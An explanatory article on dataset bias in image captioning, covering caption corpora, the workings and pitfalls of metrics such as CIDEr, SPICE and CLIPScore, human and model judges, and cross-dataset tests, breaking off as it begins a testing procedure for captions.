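# Dataset Bias in Image Captioning: Judging Whether a Benchmark Score Holds on Other Images

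## What captioning systems learn from and how they are tested

An image captioner is a system that writes a sentence, or occasionally a paragraph, describing an image. It can help a blind person find out what a photograph shows, or help a search engine match pictures to a typed query. Developers usually train a captioner on one part of a corpus, a collection of images with captions written by people, and test it on another part. Most captioners from 2015 to 2020 used COCO Captions, a set of everyday photographs with five captions each. The test score therefore measures how well a captioner describes other photographs from the same collection, but not how well it describes photographs from elsewhere.

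Agrawal, Desai and colleagues (2018) trained a captioner on COCO and tested it on *nocaps*, a set of images with objects that COCO captions rarely or never mention. For a photograph of a dolphin's fin in the sea, the captioner produced "A bird on the ocean in the ocean," while a person wrote "A dolphin fin is up in the water." For a picture of a man in a red hat holding a shotgun in the air, it produced "A man in a red shirt holding a baseball bat." On COCO's own images, the same system had scored higher than human captions on CIDEr, an automatic measure of how many informative word sequences a caption shares with captions that people wrote.

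### How a captioner works

Early captioners typically joined two neural networks, one for the image and one for the text. Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, built a well-known example. Its image encoder is a convolutional network that had already learned to classify pictures, and it turns the image into a single vector, a list of 512 numbers. Its text generator is a recurrent network, which carries a memory forward from one word to the next. The generator receives the image vector once, at the start, and outputs a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The program picks a word, feeds it back in, obtains probabilities for the next one, and carries on until a special stop word comes out. (In practice Vinyals and colleagues kept the 20 most probable unfinished sentences at each step, which worked a little better than committing to one.)

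Write $I$ for the image and $S = (S_1, \dots, S_N)$ for the words of a caption, with $S_0$ as a marker for the start. The probability of the whole caption is then a product, with one factor for each word:

$$p(S \mid I) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ so that the captions people actually wrote become as probable as possible:

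$$\theta^\star = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{(I,S)} \log p(S \mid I; \theta)$$

Each factor depends on both the picture and the words so far, and a better prediction raises the sum whether the improvement comes from the picture or from the words. After "a man holding a baseball", the word "bat" is a good guess even without the picture. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a version in which an object detector supplied words that the sentence had to include. When those words included "hat" and "rifle", the caption for the shotgun photograph was "A man in a red hat holding a baseball rifle." The model had kept the phrase from the training captions and put "rifle" where "bat" would have gone.

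The training captions also determine a captioner's vocabulary. Vinyals and colleagues kept only words that occurred at least five times in the training set, so their captioner could not output rarer words. Even a word in the vocabulary may be of little use if it is rare. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that a model could learn from a few appearances of an object's name in COCO how to use the word in a sentence, but not what the object looks like.

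The usual captioner in 2026 is a multimodal model, a language model that also takes images as input. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides such models into three parts. In the common design, a visual encoder cuts the image into small squares, such as 16 by 16 pixels, and produces a vector for each. A large language model writes the caption, and a fusion step, often a set of cross-attention layers, lets it use any of the image vectors as it produces each word. The model still generates the caption piece by piece, with probabilities that depend on the image and the text so far.

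The training data have changed more than that basic recipe. According to Vo, the early systems were built for one task and trained on relatively small datasets, whereas developers now pretrain on millions or billions of image-text pairs from the web and then tune the model to follow instructions. A user can ask the same model for a caption, a long description or an answer to a question about the picture. Data on that scale almost certainly include pictures of dolphins. The classic measurements of captioners on images from outside sources date from 2011 to 2020 and concern the older systems. They are useful for learning how such a test works and how it can mislead, but not for estimating what a 2026 model can describe.

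### The main corpora

Corpora differ in where the pictures come from and, at least as much, in who wrote the captions and why. The photographs in COCO Captions (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015, *Microsoft COCO Captions*) came from searches of the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of object categories and scene types. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, had to describe all the important parts of each scene in at least eight words. They were told not to begin with "There is", describe unimportant details, guess at what happened before or after, or give anyone a proper name.

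Two slightly older corpora, Flickr8k and Flickr30k, are closely related. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013) built Flickr8k in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*. They drew on six Flickr groups, one devoted to dogs in action, and hand-picked pictures of people or animals doing something. Young, Lai and colleagues extended it to Flickr30k in *From image descriptions to visual denotations*, adding more photographs of people in everyday activities.

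Other dataset builders collected captions that already existed. Ordonez, Kulkarni and Berg (2011), in *Im2Text*, built the SBU corpus from captions Flickr users had written for their own photographs. To filter out captions unrelated to the picture, they kept only those with a suitable length, at least two words from their lists of visual terms, and a preposition such as "on" or "under". Sharma, Ding and colleagues (2018), in *Conceptual Captions*, extracted and filtered alt text, which page authors attach to images, from billions of web pages.

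nocaps and VizWiz-Captions went back to Mechanical Turk, with different pictures. The nocaps images come from Open Images, a corpus for training object detectors. Gurari, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind*, used photographs that blind people had taken with a phone app because they wanted someone to tell them what was there.

| Corpus | Images | Source of the images | Authors of the captions |
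|---|---|---|---|
| COCO Captions | about 164,000 | Flickr, by searches built on 80 object categories | Mechanical Turk workers, five captions per image |
| Flickr8k | 8,092 | six Flickr groups | Mechanical Turk workers, five per image |
| Flickr30k | 31,783 | Flickr | crowd workers, five per image |
| SBU | about 1 million | Flickr, by very many searches | the photographs' owners |
| Conceptual Captions | about 3.3 million | web pages | authors of web pages, after automatic cleaning |
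| nocaps | 15,100 | Open Images | Mechanical Turk workers, eleven per image |
| VizWiz-Captions | 39,181 | blind users of a phone app | Mechanical Turk workers, five per image |

### Training and test splits

The makers of a corpus usually divide it into splits: training images, validation images for choosing settings, and test images for the final score. COCO has 82,783 training images, 40,504 validation images and 40,775 test images. A scoring program compares each machine caption with the reference captions that people wrote for the same image. Chen and colleagues published the reference captions for the training and validation images but kept those for the test images on a server, to which developers submit their captions. Vinyals and colleagues also reported results on 4,000 images picked at random from the validation split.

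A random split exposes a captioner that has only memorized its training images and captions, because it will do badly on new images. It cannot reveal a bias shared by the whole corpus. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the photographs show a baseball game. In a test split of $n$ images chosen at random, the expected fraction is also $q$, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. If $q$ is 5 percent and $n$ is 4,000, the standard deviation is about a third of a percentage point, so the training and test sets will usually contain nearly the same share of baseball photographs.

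The calculation works for any property, such as an object, a camera angle or a turn of phrase, even if nobody has thought to look for it. If $q$ is zero, the test split has no examples either, so a captioner's score doesn't suffer if it can't describe them. If $q$ is one, every test caption has the property. COCO banned proper names, so nearly every caption should lack them, assuming the workers obeyed, and a captioner that has learned to leave them out gets credit for it on the test.

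Vinyals and colleagues found that 80 percent of the time, the sentence their captioner ranked highest for an image already appeared word for word in the training captions. They attributed this to the small training set, which made it easy for the model to reuse whole sentences. Yet the system matched human captions on CIDEr. Reused sentences can score that well on new photographs only if those photographs resemble the training ones or the metric is lenient, and probably both were true.

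A hidden test set can still share the biases of the training data. The release notes for Google's *Conceptual Captions* describe a hidden test set of about 12,500 examples and list as an advantage that evaluation uses "an unbiased, large number of images". Hiding the examples prevents developers from tuning their systems to the answers, but the set is unbiased only as a sample of Conceptual Captions. Its captions average 10.2 tokens (roughly words), close to the training captions' average of 10.3. Hodosh and colleagues described their own test images more precisely, as disjoint from the training data but "drawn from the same domain".

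### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the process that produced the training data and the one that produces the images on which people use the system. Images from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and images from a different source are out-of-distribution. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found the same idea in the literature under at least six other names and proposed a single definition: the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs between training and test. They were writing about classifiers. For a captioner the input is an image $I$ and the label is a caption $S$, so there is a shift when

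$$P_{\text{train}}(I, S) \neq P_{\text{test}}(I, S)$$

The joint distribution of images and captions factors into $P(I)\,P(S \mid I)$, where $P(I)$ is how often each kind of image appears and $P(S \mid I)$ is how likely people are to write each caption for a given image. Either term can change alone, or both can change together.

**The images change.** Blind people took the photographs in VizWiz-Captions and could not check how they came out. For 31.5 percent of the photographs, at least one of five workers said the quality was too poor to recognise the content, and 63 percent contained text, often on packaging. If the workers who captioned COCO described these photographs under the same rules, the distribution of images, $P(I)$, would change while the distribution of captions for a given image, $P(S \mid I)$, stayed the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term covariate shift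 for this case.

The same image can get different captions in different datasets, which is concept shift. One photograph in SBU carries its owner's caption, "Emma in her hat looking super cute". COCO's rules would not let a worker name Emma, so the worker would presumably write something about a girl in a hat. Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 SBU captions and found that 67 gave information that nobody could get from the image, such as the names of people and places. They explain that people who caption a photograph for others leave out what everyone can see. A captioner can therefore score badly against such captions even if it interprets every image correctly.

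Caption corpora usually differ in both their images and how people described them, a case that Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought rarer than other kinds of dataset shift and so hard that they considered it impossible to solve. SBU differs from Flickr8k in its photographs as well as its captions. In the same sample of 100 SBU photographs, 60 showed no people or animals. Gurari and colleagues asked their workers to describe whatever might matter to a blind person, an instruction that COCO's workers did not get. Agrawal and colleagues copied COCO's captioning page almost exactly for nocaps, but they showed the workers who wrote the final captions a list of the objects in each image, because a worker in a pilot study had described a red panda as "a brown rodent". A COCO-trained captioner tested on nocaps therefore faces both unfamiliar objects and reference captions by people who had help naming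 them, and the score alone does not separate the two effects.

For some images the separation is not even well defined. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that a conditional distribution has a definite value only where the inputs can actually occur. If the process behind COCO never yields a dolphin, then $P_{\text{train}}(S \mid I)$ for a picture of a dolphin can be anything at all, and so can any average difference in captioning that includes such pictures. Their remedy is to stop comparing captions for the same image. A method from optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another, matches training inputs mostly with nearby test inputs, and the shift in labelling becomes the average distance between the label distributions of each matched pair:

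$$\mathbb{E}_{(I_1, I_2) \sim \gamma^*}\left[\, W_1\big(P_{\text{train}}(S \mid I_1),\, P_{\text{test}}(S \mid I_2)\big) \right]$$

Here $\gamma^*$ is the matching and $W_1$ is a standard distance between distributions. Chen and Xia tried the measure on enzyme data and two image-classification sets, not on captions. Applied to captions, it would depend heavily on which images count as near each other. If the COCO image nearest to a photo of a dolphin's fin shows a seabird on the water, the captions for the two will differ, and the measure will attribute part of the gap to a change in how people caption, even though both groups of people would use the same word for a dolphin.

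## Scoring captions and reading near-human results

When a captioner scores lower on one test set than on another, the cause can be the captioner, the images or the scoring method. The best-known results on COCO and nocaps use CIDEr (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014), which compares a caption with reference captions. Some other scores compare the caption with the image directly. People or multimodal models can also judge captions.

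### How CIDEr works

The scoring program breaks every caption into n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words, for $n$ from 1 to 4. It gives n-gram $k$ in caption $s$ a weight that depends on how often it occurs there and how rare it is across the test set:

$$g_k(s) = \frac{h_k(s)}{\sum_l h_l(s)} \, \log \frac{M}{d_k}$$

Here $h_k(s)$ is the number of times the n-gram occurs in the caption, $M$ is the number of test images, and $d_k$ is the number of images with at least one reference caption that contains it. If every image has a reference with the word "a", that word gets the weight $\log 1 = 0$.

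For each length $n$ the weights form a vector $\mathbf{g}^n$. The program takes the cosine between the vector of the candidate caption $c$ and that of each of the $m$ references $s_j$, then averages over references and lengths:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{\mathbf{g}^n(c)\cdot \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)}{\lVert \mathbf{g}^n(c)\rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{g}^n(s_j)\rVert}$$

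Suppose a captioner produces "a dog runs outside" for an image that two people described as "a dog runs fast" and "a corgi plays outside". The test set has 1,000 images. "A" appears in the references for all of them, "corgi" only in the references for this image, and each of the other words in the references for 100 images. Using base-10 logarithms (the base doesn't affect a cosine), "a" has weight 0, "corgi" has weight 3 and every other word has weight 1. The first factor of the weight cancels out here because no caption repeats a word.

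For single words, the candidate shares "dog" and "runs" with the first reference, which gives a cosine of $2/(\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt3) = 0.67$. It shares only "outside" with the second, and "corgi" makes that reference's vector long, so the cosine is $1/(\sqrt3\cdot\sqrt{11}) = 0.17$.

For pairs, let "a dog" occur with 100 images (weight 1) and "dog runs", "runs outside" and "runs fast" with 10 images each (weight 2). For triples, let "a dog runs" occur with 10 images (weight 2), and "dog runs outside" and "dog runs fast" with one each (weight 3).

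| Length of sequence | Cosine with "a dog runs fast" | Cosine with "a corgi plays outside" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.42 |
| 2 words | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 3 words | 4/13 = 0.31 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 4 words | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of the last column is 0.21, which is the caption's CIDEr score.

The same photograph and three captions could instead be in a test set of 1,000 dog photographs, where every sequence containing "dog" is ten times as common. "Dog" and "a dog" would then weigh 0, "dog runs" and "a dog runs" would weigh 1, and the two triples that weighed 3 would weigh 2. If all other weights stayed the same, the score would fall by a third, to 0.14, even though the caption and references are unchanged.

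CIDEr's weights all change when a model is tested on outside images, so part of a drop in its score can come from the weights alone. A tester can remove that part by computing one set of weights from both test sets combined. Scoring human captions on both sets, as Agrawal and colleagues did for nocaps, is a rougher check that also picks up differences in how people caption them.

The COCO server uses a variant called CIDEr-D. Vedantam and colleagues designed it to be harder to game, after finding that the basic score could rise when a sentence repeated words that were likely to match. CIDEr-D limits the credit for repetition, treats "dog" and "dogs" as different words, and multiplies each cosine by a factor that depends on the difference in length $\Delta$ between the candidate and the reference:

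$$e^{-\Delta^2/72}$$

It then multiplies the result by 10, so the example caption would get 2.1. A length difference of six words lowers the score by about 40 percent. A difference of twenty words lowers it by more than 99 percent, so a 30-word description scores almost nothing against a 10-word reference even if every word is correct. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* that longer captions often lose marks on COCO for this kind of reason, although they may be better descriptions.

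Readers need to know the scale of a CIDEr score to interpret it. Vinyals and colleagues report CIDEr as 0.943 in one table and as 99.8 in another, where they multiply the score by a further 100. A CIDEr-D of 0.943 corresponds to an average similarity of only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The number of reference captions also affects the score. Chen and colleagues collected one extra human caption for every COCO test image and scored these captions as they would a model's. Their CIDEr-D score was 0.854 with five references per image and 0.910 with forty. Their score on BLEU-4, an older metric, rose from 0.217 to 0.471.

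To test how well CIDEr tracks human judgment, Vedantam and colleagues showed workers two candidate captions and one reference, without the image, and asked which candidate was more similar to the reference. With 48 references per image, CIDEr picked the same winner as the workers for 84 percent of the pairs. It distinguished a human caption of the right photograph from a human caption of another photograph 99.7 percent of the time. When both candidates were human captions of the right photograph, agreement fell to 71.8 percent, where guessing would give 50. The workers were also judging similarity rather than quality, and Vedantam and colleagues warn that "What humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like."

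### BLEU, SPICE and CLIPScore

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, is based on the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in at least one reference, with a penalty for captions that are too short. In the example, all four words of "a dog runs outside" occur in a reference, as do two of its three pairs and one of its two triples, but the full four-word sequence does not. BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of these four shares, so one zero makes the score zero. For this reason, the COCO server pools the counts over all images before it takes the mean.

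Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *SPICE*, tried to score meaning instead of wording. Their program parses each caption into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations. *Are metrics measuring what they should?* (2022) gives the score as

$$\text{SPICE} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of the candidate's items that also occur in the references, and $R$ is the share of the references' items that also occur in the candidate. Take "a brown dog on a beach", which yields four items: dog, beach, dog is brown, dog on beach. If the references yield dog, beach, ball, dog is wet and dog on beach, then $P$ is 3/4, $R$ is 3/5 and SPICE is 0.67. The formula has no rarity weights, so SPICE does not change scale in the way CIDEr does. Its weakness is grammar. According to Cui, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning*, it largely ignores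 sentence structure and can give high scores to long sentences that repeat the same clause.

CLIPScore (2021) uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, to measure how close a caption's vector is to the image's. It needs no reference captions, so it is easy to apply to new images, but the result depends on how well CLIP represents images of that kind.

### People and models as judges

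Human ratings are slower and more expensive than automatic scores, and can contradict them. Vinyals and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers grade captions for Flickr8k from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). Their captioner averaged 2.37 and the human captions 3.89. On BLEU-1, which counts only single words, the same captioner scored 63 and the human captions 70. A reader who saw only the BLEU scores would have thought the captioner nearly as good as a person.

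Since about 2023, researchers have also used multimodal models as judges. Given an image, a judge model grades a single caption or picks the better of two. It can assess long descriptions and needs no reference captions, although some testers supply one to help it with unclear details.

Tang and colleagues score captions indirectly, by having an image generator redraw the picture from the caption alone and a judge model answer questions about the redrawing. The more questions the judge gets right, the higher the caption's score. Over ten sets of visual tasks, the average was 52.3 with the original images, 43.7 with redrawings from the best captioner they tried, and 20.8 with redrawings from a Show and Tell model. The 8.6-point gap between the first two reflects both information missing from the caption and mistakes by the generator. A simplified redrawing may even be easier for the judge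 than the original. Tang and colleagues say that agreement with human opinion still needs separate testing.

### The 2015 COCO challenge

The 2015 COCO challenge, a public competition, produced the best-documented conflict between automatic scores and human judges. Vinyals and colleagues, whose team from Google came first on CIDEr and tied for first with the judges, published these results:

| Measure | Google's captioner | Human captions |
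|---|---|---|
| CIDEr (five references) | 0.943 | 0.854 |
| METEOR | 0.254 | 0.252 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Judged as good as or better than a human caption | 27.3% | 63.8% |
| Judges took it for a human caption | 31.7% | 67.5% |
| Correctness, from 1 to 5 | 4.11 | 4.84 |
| Detail, from 1 to 5 | 2.74 | 3.43 |

The right comparison for the captioner's 27.3 percent is the 63.8 percent for human captions, which is well below 100 because judges often rate one person's caption worse than another's. The captioner scores higher than people on every automatic metric in the table but lower on every human judgment.

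With forty references per image, people ranked 13th of 16 on BLEU-4, 11th on ROUGE (a score based on shared words in the same order), 6th on CIDEr and 3rd on METEOR. METEOR counts synonyms and related word forms as matches, which may be why people did better on it.

The Google team had also tuned its system to CIDEr, using the score to choose how many unfinished sentences the program keeps at each step. Reducing that number from 20 to 3 improved CIDEr more than any other single change. It also reduced the share of captions that were copied word for word from the training set, from 80 to 60 percent, so tuning to the score probably did some good here. But a score that developers have used to choose settings is no longer an independent check on the result.

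The automatic scores might still rank the captioners correctly, even if they ranked people wrongly. Cui and colleagues tested this on 12 challenge entries by correlating each score with the share of captions that judges found as good as a human's or better. The correlation was -0.02 for BLEU-4, 0.09 for ROUGE, 0.44 for CIDEr, 0.61 for METEOR and 0.76 for SPICE. With so few entries, 0.44 could easily be chance ($p = 0.13$). A further weakness is that the judges had graded captions for the test images, while Cui and colleagues could score only captions for the validation images and assumed that the two would match.

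Their own alternative was a neural network trained to tell human captions from machine captions, which grades a caption by how human it seems. It reached 0.94, but only after they added deliberately bad captions to its training data. An earlier version gave high scores to human captions of the wrong image and to strings of random words, because it had learned to rely on rare words, which are far more common in human captions than in machine captions.

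### Why a typical sentence can beat a person

The same difference in vocabulary helps explain the challenge results. Suppose 60 percent of people would call the animal in a photograph a "dog", 20 percent a "puppy" and 20 percent a "corgi". A captioner that always outputs "dog" matches a randomly chosen reference 60 percent of the time. A randomly chosen person's word matches it 44 percent of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.44$).

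This holds in general. If people choose option $i$ with probability $p_i$, two people agree with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$, while a captioner that always picks the most common option agrees with a person with probability $\max_i p_i$. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \;\le\; \max_i p_i \sum_i p_i \;=\; \max_i p_i$$

The captioner and the people score equally only when all the options people use are equally common. Otherwise the captioner scores higher, even though it has recognised nothing that the people missed. For example, it outscores the person who wrote "corgi" even if the dog is a corgi.

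Captioners tend to leave out words that people use only some of the time, because they look for the most probable sentence. Chen and colleagues estimated how likely a person is to use a given word when the thing it names is in the picture, and found that the probability is high for "elephant" and low for "bright". A captioner therefore loses little of its score by leaving out "bright", while a person who includes the word will often find that it appears in none of the five reference captions.

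Human captions score worse when the metric matches longer sequences, because there are many more ways to phrase four words than to choose one. More references give an unusual but accurate phrase a better chance of a match, which fits the rise in the human BLEU-4 score from 0.217 to 0.471. A CIDEr score above the human baseline therefore means that the system's captions are closer to the typical reference caption than one person's caption is, not necessarily that they describe the image better.

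Some human baselines are also flawed because the human caption is one of the five references, so it is compared with only the other four, while the machine's caption is compared with all five. Vinyals and colleagues corrected for this in their BLEU-1 comparison by raising the human score by the average gain from a fifth reference. The extra caption that Chen and colleagues collected avoids the problem.

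### Human comparisons of recent models

Current multimodal models can write a paragraph where the older captioners wrote a sentence. Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, compared 14 such models with people on detailed descriptions. The images came from DOCCI, a set of everyday photographs with long, careful human descriptions. Annotators saw an image with two descriptions, without knowing who or what had written them, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The instructions told them to look for precision and important information, to punish invented objects severely and not to favour length. Cheng and colleagues collected 6,522 verdicts, at an average of 142 seconds each, and fitted a strength $s_i$ to every participant such that

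$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

GPT-4o's descriptions did as well as the human ones or slightly better, while most open-weight models did much worse. This is much better evidence than a CIDEr score, because the annotators could see the image and did not have to reward similarity to a reference. They sometimes preferred GPT-4o's description because the human one left something out, such as a poster in a window behind a yacht.

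The result supports the claim that these annotators found GPT-4o's detailed descriptions of everyday photographs about as good, on average, as careful human ones. The annotators were all graduate students in natural language processing, and four of them co-wrote the paper. The claim does not extend to artworks or medical images, which Cheng and colleagues list as missing. An even record against people also doesn't show that the models' mistakes are no more serious, because a model can win half its comparisons and still occasionally get something badly wrong. The models had trouble with unusual scenes, small but important details and clocks. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, gave the time as 1:53 when it was about 1:07, an error that would matter more to a blind person who wants to know the time than how well the model described the wall.

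Cheng and colleagues also checked how often automatic scorers matched their annotators' verdicts, including ties, and how well each scorer reproduced the model ranking.

| Scorer | Same verdict as the annotator | Rank correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 32.5% | -0.57 |
| CIDEr | 38.4% | -0.28 |
| SPICE | 41.7% | 0.28 |
| BLEU-4 | 47.4% | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 57.6% | 0.79 |
| Length alone (longer wins) | 58.5% | 0.71 |
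| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 0.93 |
| A second annotator | 68.3% | not measured |

CIDEr and CLIPScore tended to rank the models in reverse order. METEOR, the best of the older scores, agreed with annotators slightly less often than a rule that picks the longer description. GPT-4o did best, though it fell further behind the second annotator when the two models were close in quality. It was also one of the ranked captioners, so some of the captions it judged were its own. Its verdicts shifted a model's win rate by 4.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.2 for METEOR.

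Xu, Duan and colleagues present ICBench, a newer and much larger collection of ratings, in *ITIScore* (2026). They took 2,040 images from free photography websites and had ten models write one short and one long caption for each. Fifteen people rated every caption on three qualities, for a total of 1,836,000 ratings. All the captions came from models, so ICBench can show which model people rate higher, but not whether any model reaches human level. The ratings run from 0 to 100, but Xu and colleagues standardised each rater's marks first, so 80 does not mean 80 percent of a perfect caption.

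Even the ranking of the models depends on the criterion. For short captions, ChatGPT-5 led Gemini 3.0 Flash on relevance, by 88.6 to 84.6, but trailed it on conciseness, by 70.8 to 78.0. For long captions, it led on relevance again but trailed by ten points on completeness. Someone who wants full descriptions of unfamiliar scenes would therefore choose a different model from someone who wants short labels.

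### When the scorer fails on unfamiliar images

Judge models and CLIPScore rely on neural networks with their own training data, so a change of images can affect them as well as the captioner. Inoue, Goto and colleagues (2025) measured this in *DISCODE* with a benchmark called MCEval, which has 1,000 images from each of six domains, including paintings, clip art and very rough drawings (Quickdraw). For each image, three annotators chose the better of two captions written by commercial models, and the researchers replaced any image on which the annotators disagreed. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each scorer picked the annotators' choice, where guessing would give 50%.

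| Scorer | Photographs | Paintings | Sketches | Quickdraw | Clip art | Infographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 66.7 | 64.5 | 68.7 | 62.8 | 64.5 | 60.2 |
| CLIPScore | 79.2 | 78.0 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| PAC-S | 80.7 | 71.1 | 69.7 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 58.7 |
| FLEUR | 84.7 | 83.6 | 80.4 | 45.6 | 79.9 | 86.0 |
| FLEUR with a larger model | 86.9 | 84.3 | 83.1 | 76.3 | 82.0 | 82.3 |
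| DISCODE | 87.8 | 85.2 | 83.9 | 78.5 | 83.5 | 82.8 |

PAC-S, a relative of CLIPScore with extra training, is slightly better than CLIPScore on photographs and worse on everything else. Inoue and colleagues suspect that the extra training concentrated on photographs. FLEUR, which uses a multimodal model to grade captions, does well on five domains but worse than guessing on Quickdraw. A tester who used FLEUR to compare a captioner's performance on photographs and rough drawings would learn very little about the captioner, and could not foresee this problem from FLEUR's good results on the other domains.

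DISCODE is their attempt at a sturdier judge. A multimodal model grades a caption by producing a digit, and it assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9. FLEUR takes the average of the digits under those probabilities. Inoue and colleagues noticed that the model often gives too much probability to certain digits, such as 0, whereas the grades of many people usually cluster around one value. DISCODE therefore combines the model's probabilities $p_{\text{model}}$ with a bell curve $q$ around the digit that the model thought most likely. Their solution amounts to

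$$p(x) \;\propto\; p_{\text{model}}(x)^{1/\alpha}\; q(x)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

and the final grade is the average digit under $p$. At $\alpha = 1$ the model's own probabilities remain as they were, and at smaller values the bell curve counts for more.

DISCODE helps, but less than a comparison with the original FLEUR suggests. Replacing FLEUR's model with the larger one that DISCODE uses raises average accuracy from 76.7 to 82.5 percent, and the new calculation adds only 1.1 points more. Because the bell curve is centered on the model's first choice of score, DISCODE can make an erratic score more stable but cannot correct one that is based on a misreading of the drawing. It also needs access to the model's internal values, which companies do not provide for models such as GPT-4o.

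Training a scorer on human ratings creates a similar risk. Xu and colleagues trained ITIScore, which compares the original image with one redrawn from the caption, on part of ICBench and tested it on another part. For the relevance of long captions, its correlation with human ratings was 0.61, compared with 0.45 for ChatGPT-5 as a judge. On LongCap-Arena, a benchmark it had not trained on, ITIScore led by only 0.47 to 0.43. Most of its lead on ICBench came from testing on the same collection that supplied its training data.

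### Which score to use

The choice depends on the question, and for images from a new source it also depends on whether anyone has checked the scorer there.

| Question | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Does a new version of a captioner come closer to the reference captions on the same test set? | CIDEr, with the same references and the same weights |
| Do short captions name the right objects, attributes and relations? | SPICE, plus a look for repeated clauses |
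| Which of several models writes better long descriptions? | blind comparisons by people, or a judge model that agrees with people on such images |
| Has quality fallen on images from a new source? | human ratings on both sets with the same instructions, or an automatic scorer checked against people on both |
| Is the captioner as good as a person? | blind comparisons with human captions of the images in question, with human captions also compared with each other |
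| Can people rely on a particular detail, such as a time or a label? | a direct count of errors in that detail |

A few hundred human judgments can be enough to check a scorer. If people compare 200 pairs of captions from each of two image sources, and the scorer agrees with them about 80 percent of the time, the agreement rate for each source has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200}$, or about 3 percentage points. The difference between the two rates then has a standard error of about 4 points. This is precise enough to detect a drop like CLIPScore's 12.5 points between photographs and infographics, but not a drop of 3 or 4 points.

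## Testing a captioner on images from another source

In 2011, object recognition researchers trained and tested nearly every system on a single image collection, much as captioning researchers would a few years later. Torralba and Efros found virtually no papers that tested a system on a different collection, so they ran that experiment in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*. They used six collections with labelled cars and people. For each collection, they trained a classifier to find images that contain a car, using 500 images with a car and 2,000 without. They then tested each classifier on all six collections, with 50 car images and 1,000 others in each test.

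The table gives each classifier's average precision. This score is 100 if the classifier ranks every image with a car above every image without one, and about 5 if it ranks the images at random. Bold marks the tests on a classifier's own collection.

| Trained on | Caltech-101 | ImageNet | LabelMe | MSRC | PASCAL | SUN09 | Average on the other five | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | **96.9** | 33.1 | 31.1 | 42.1 | 19.5 | 7.5 | 26.7 | 73% |
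| ImageNet | 52.3 | **57.4** | 29.6 | 42.7 | 36.0 | 11.4 | 34.4 | 40% |
| LabelMe | 43.6 | 22.9 | **34.0** | 24.5 | 16.7 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 28% |
| MSRC | 40.3 | 32.6 | 27.0 | **68.4** | 24.9 | 9.3 | 26.8 | 61% |
| PASCAL | 44.2 | 43.9 | 25.5 | 39.4 | **35.2** | 10.1 | 32.6 | 7% |
| SUN09 | 16.9 | 14.6 | 29.5 | 21.9 | 16.3 | **28.2** | 19.8 | 30% |
| Average of the other five classifiers | 39.4 | 29.4 | 28.5 | 34.1 | 22.7 | 10.6 | | |

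On average, the classifiers scored 53.4 on their own collections and 27.5 on the others. Torralba and Efros say that a drop this large would turn the winner of the PASCAL competition into one of the worst entries.

### Rows, columns and scores that rise

Each row follows one classifier across the test sets. On average, the PASCAL classifier's score fell by only 7 percent on the other collections, and the Caltech-101 classifier's fell by 73 percent. But the test images change along a row, and some collections are easier than others. Classifiers trained on other collections did best on Caltech-101 and MSRC, where they averaged 39.4 and 34.1. The PASCAL classifier scored higher on ImageNet, Caltech-101 and MSRC than on PASCAL's own images, so its small average drop doesn't show how badly it did on SUN09.

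Each column keeps the test images fixed and changes the training set. On PASCAL's images, the PASCAL classifier scored 35.2 and the other five averaged 22.7, 36 percent lower. For LabelMe, the pattern is reversed, with a larger drop along the row (28 percent) than down the column (16 percent).

The "person" classifiers trained on PASCAL and ImageNet show drops of -31 percent and -63 percent, meaning that they scored higher on average on other collections than on their own, where both scored 20.7. Their averages are higher because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy. The ImageNet classifier scored 76.7 on Caltech-101 and 61.0 on MSRC, but averaged 10.6 on the other three collections, about half its score on ImageNet. The PASCAL classifier averaged 12.2 with the same two easy collections left out.

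A row shows how one system does on images from different sources, which is useful to someone who has that system and wants to use it elsewhere. A column compares systems trained on different sources by testing them on the same images. This comes closer to measuring dataset bias, because it shows how much a system loses on those images by having trained on others. The comparison requires a second system, trained on the outside source. If none is available, captions written by people can be used to gauge how hard the images are.

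### The procedure for captions

A captioning test can follow the same plan.

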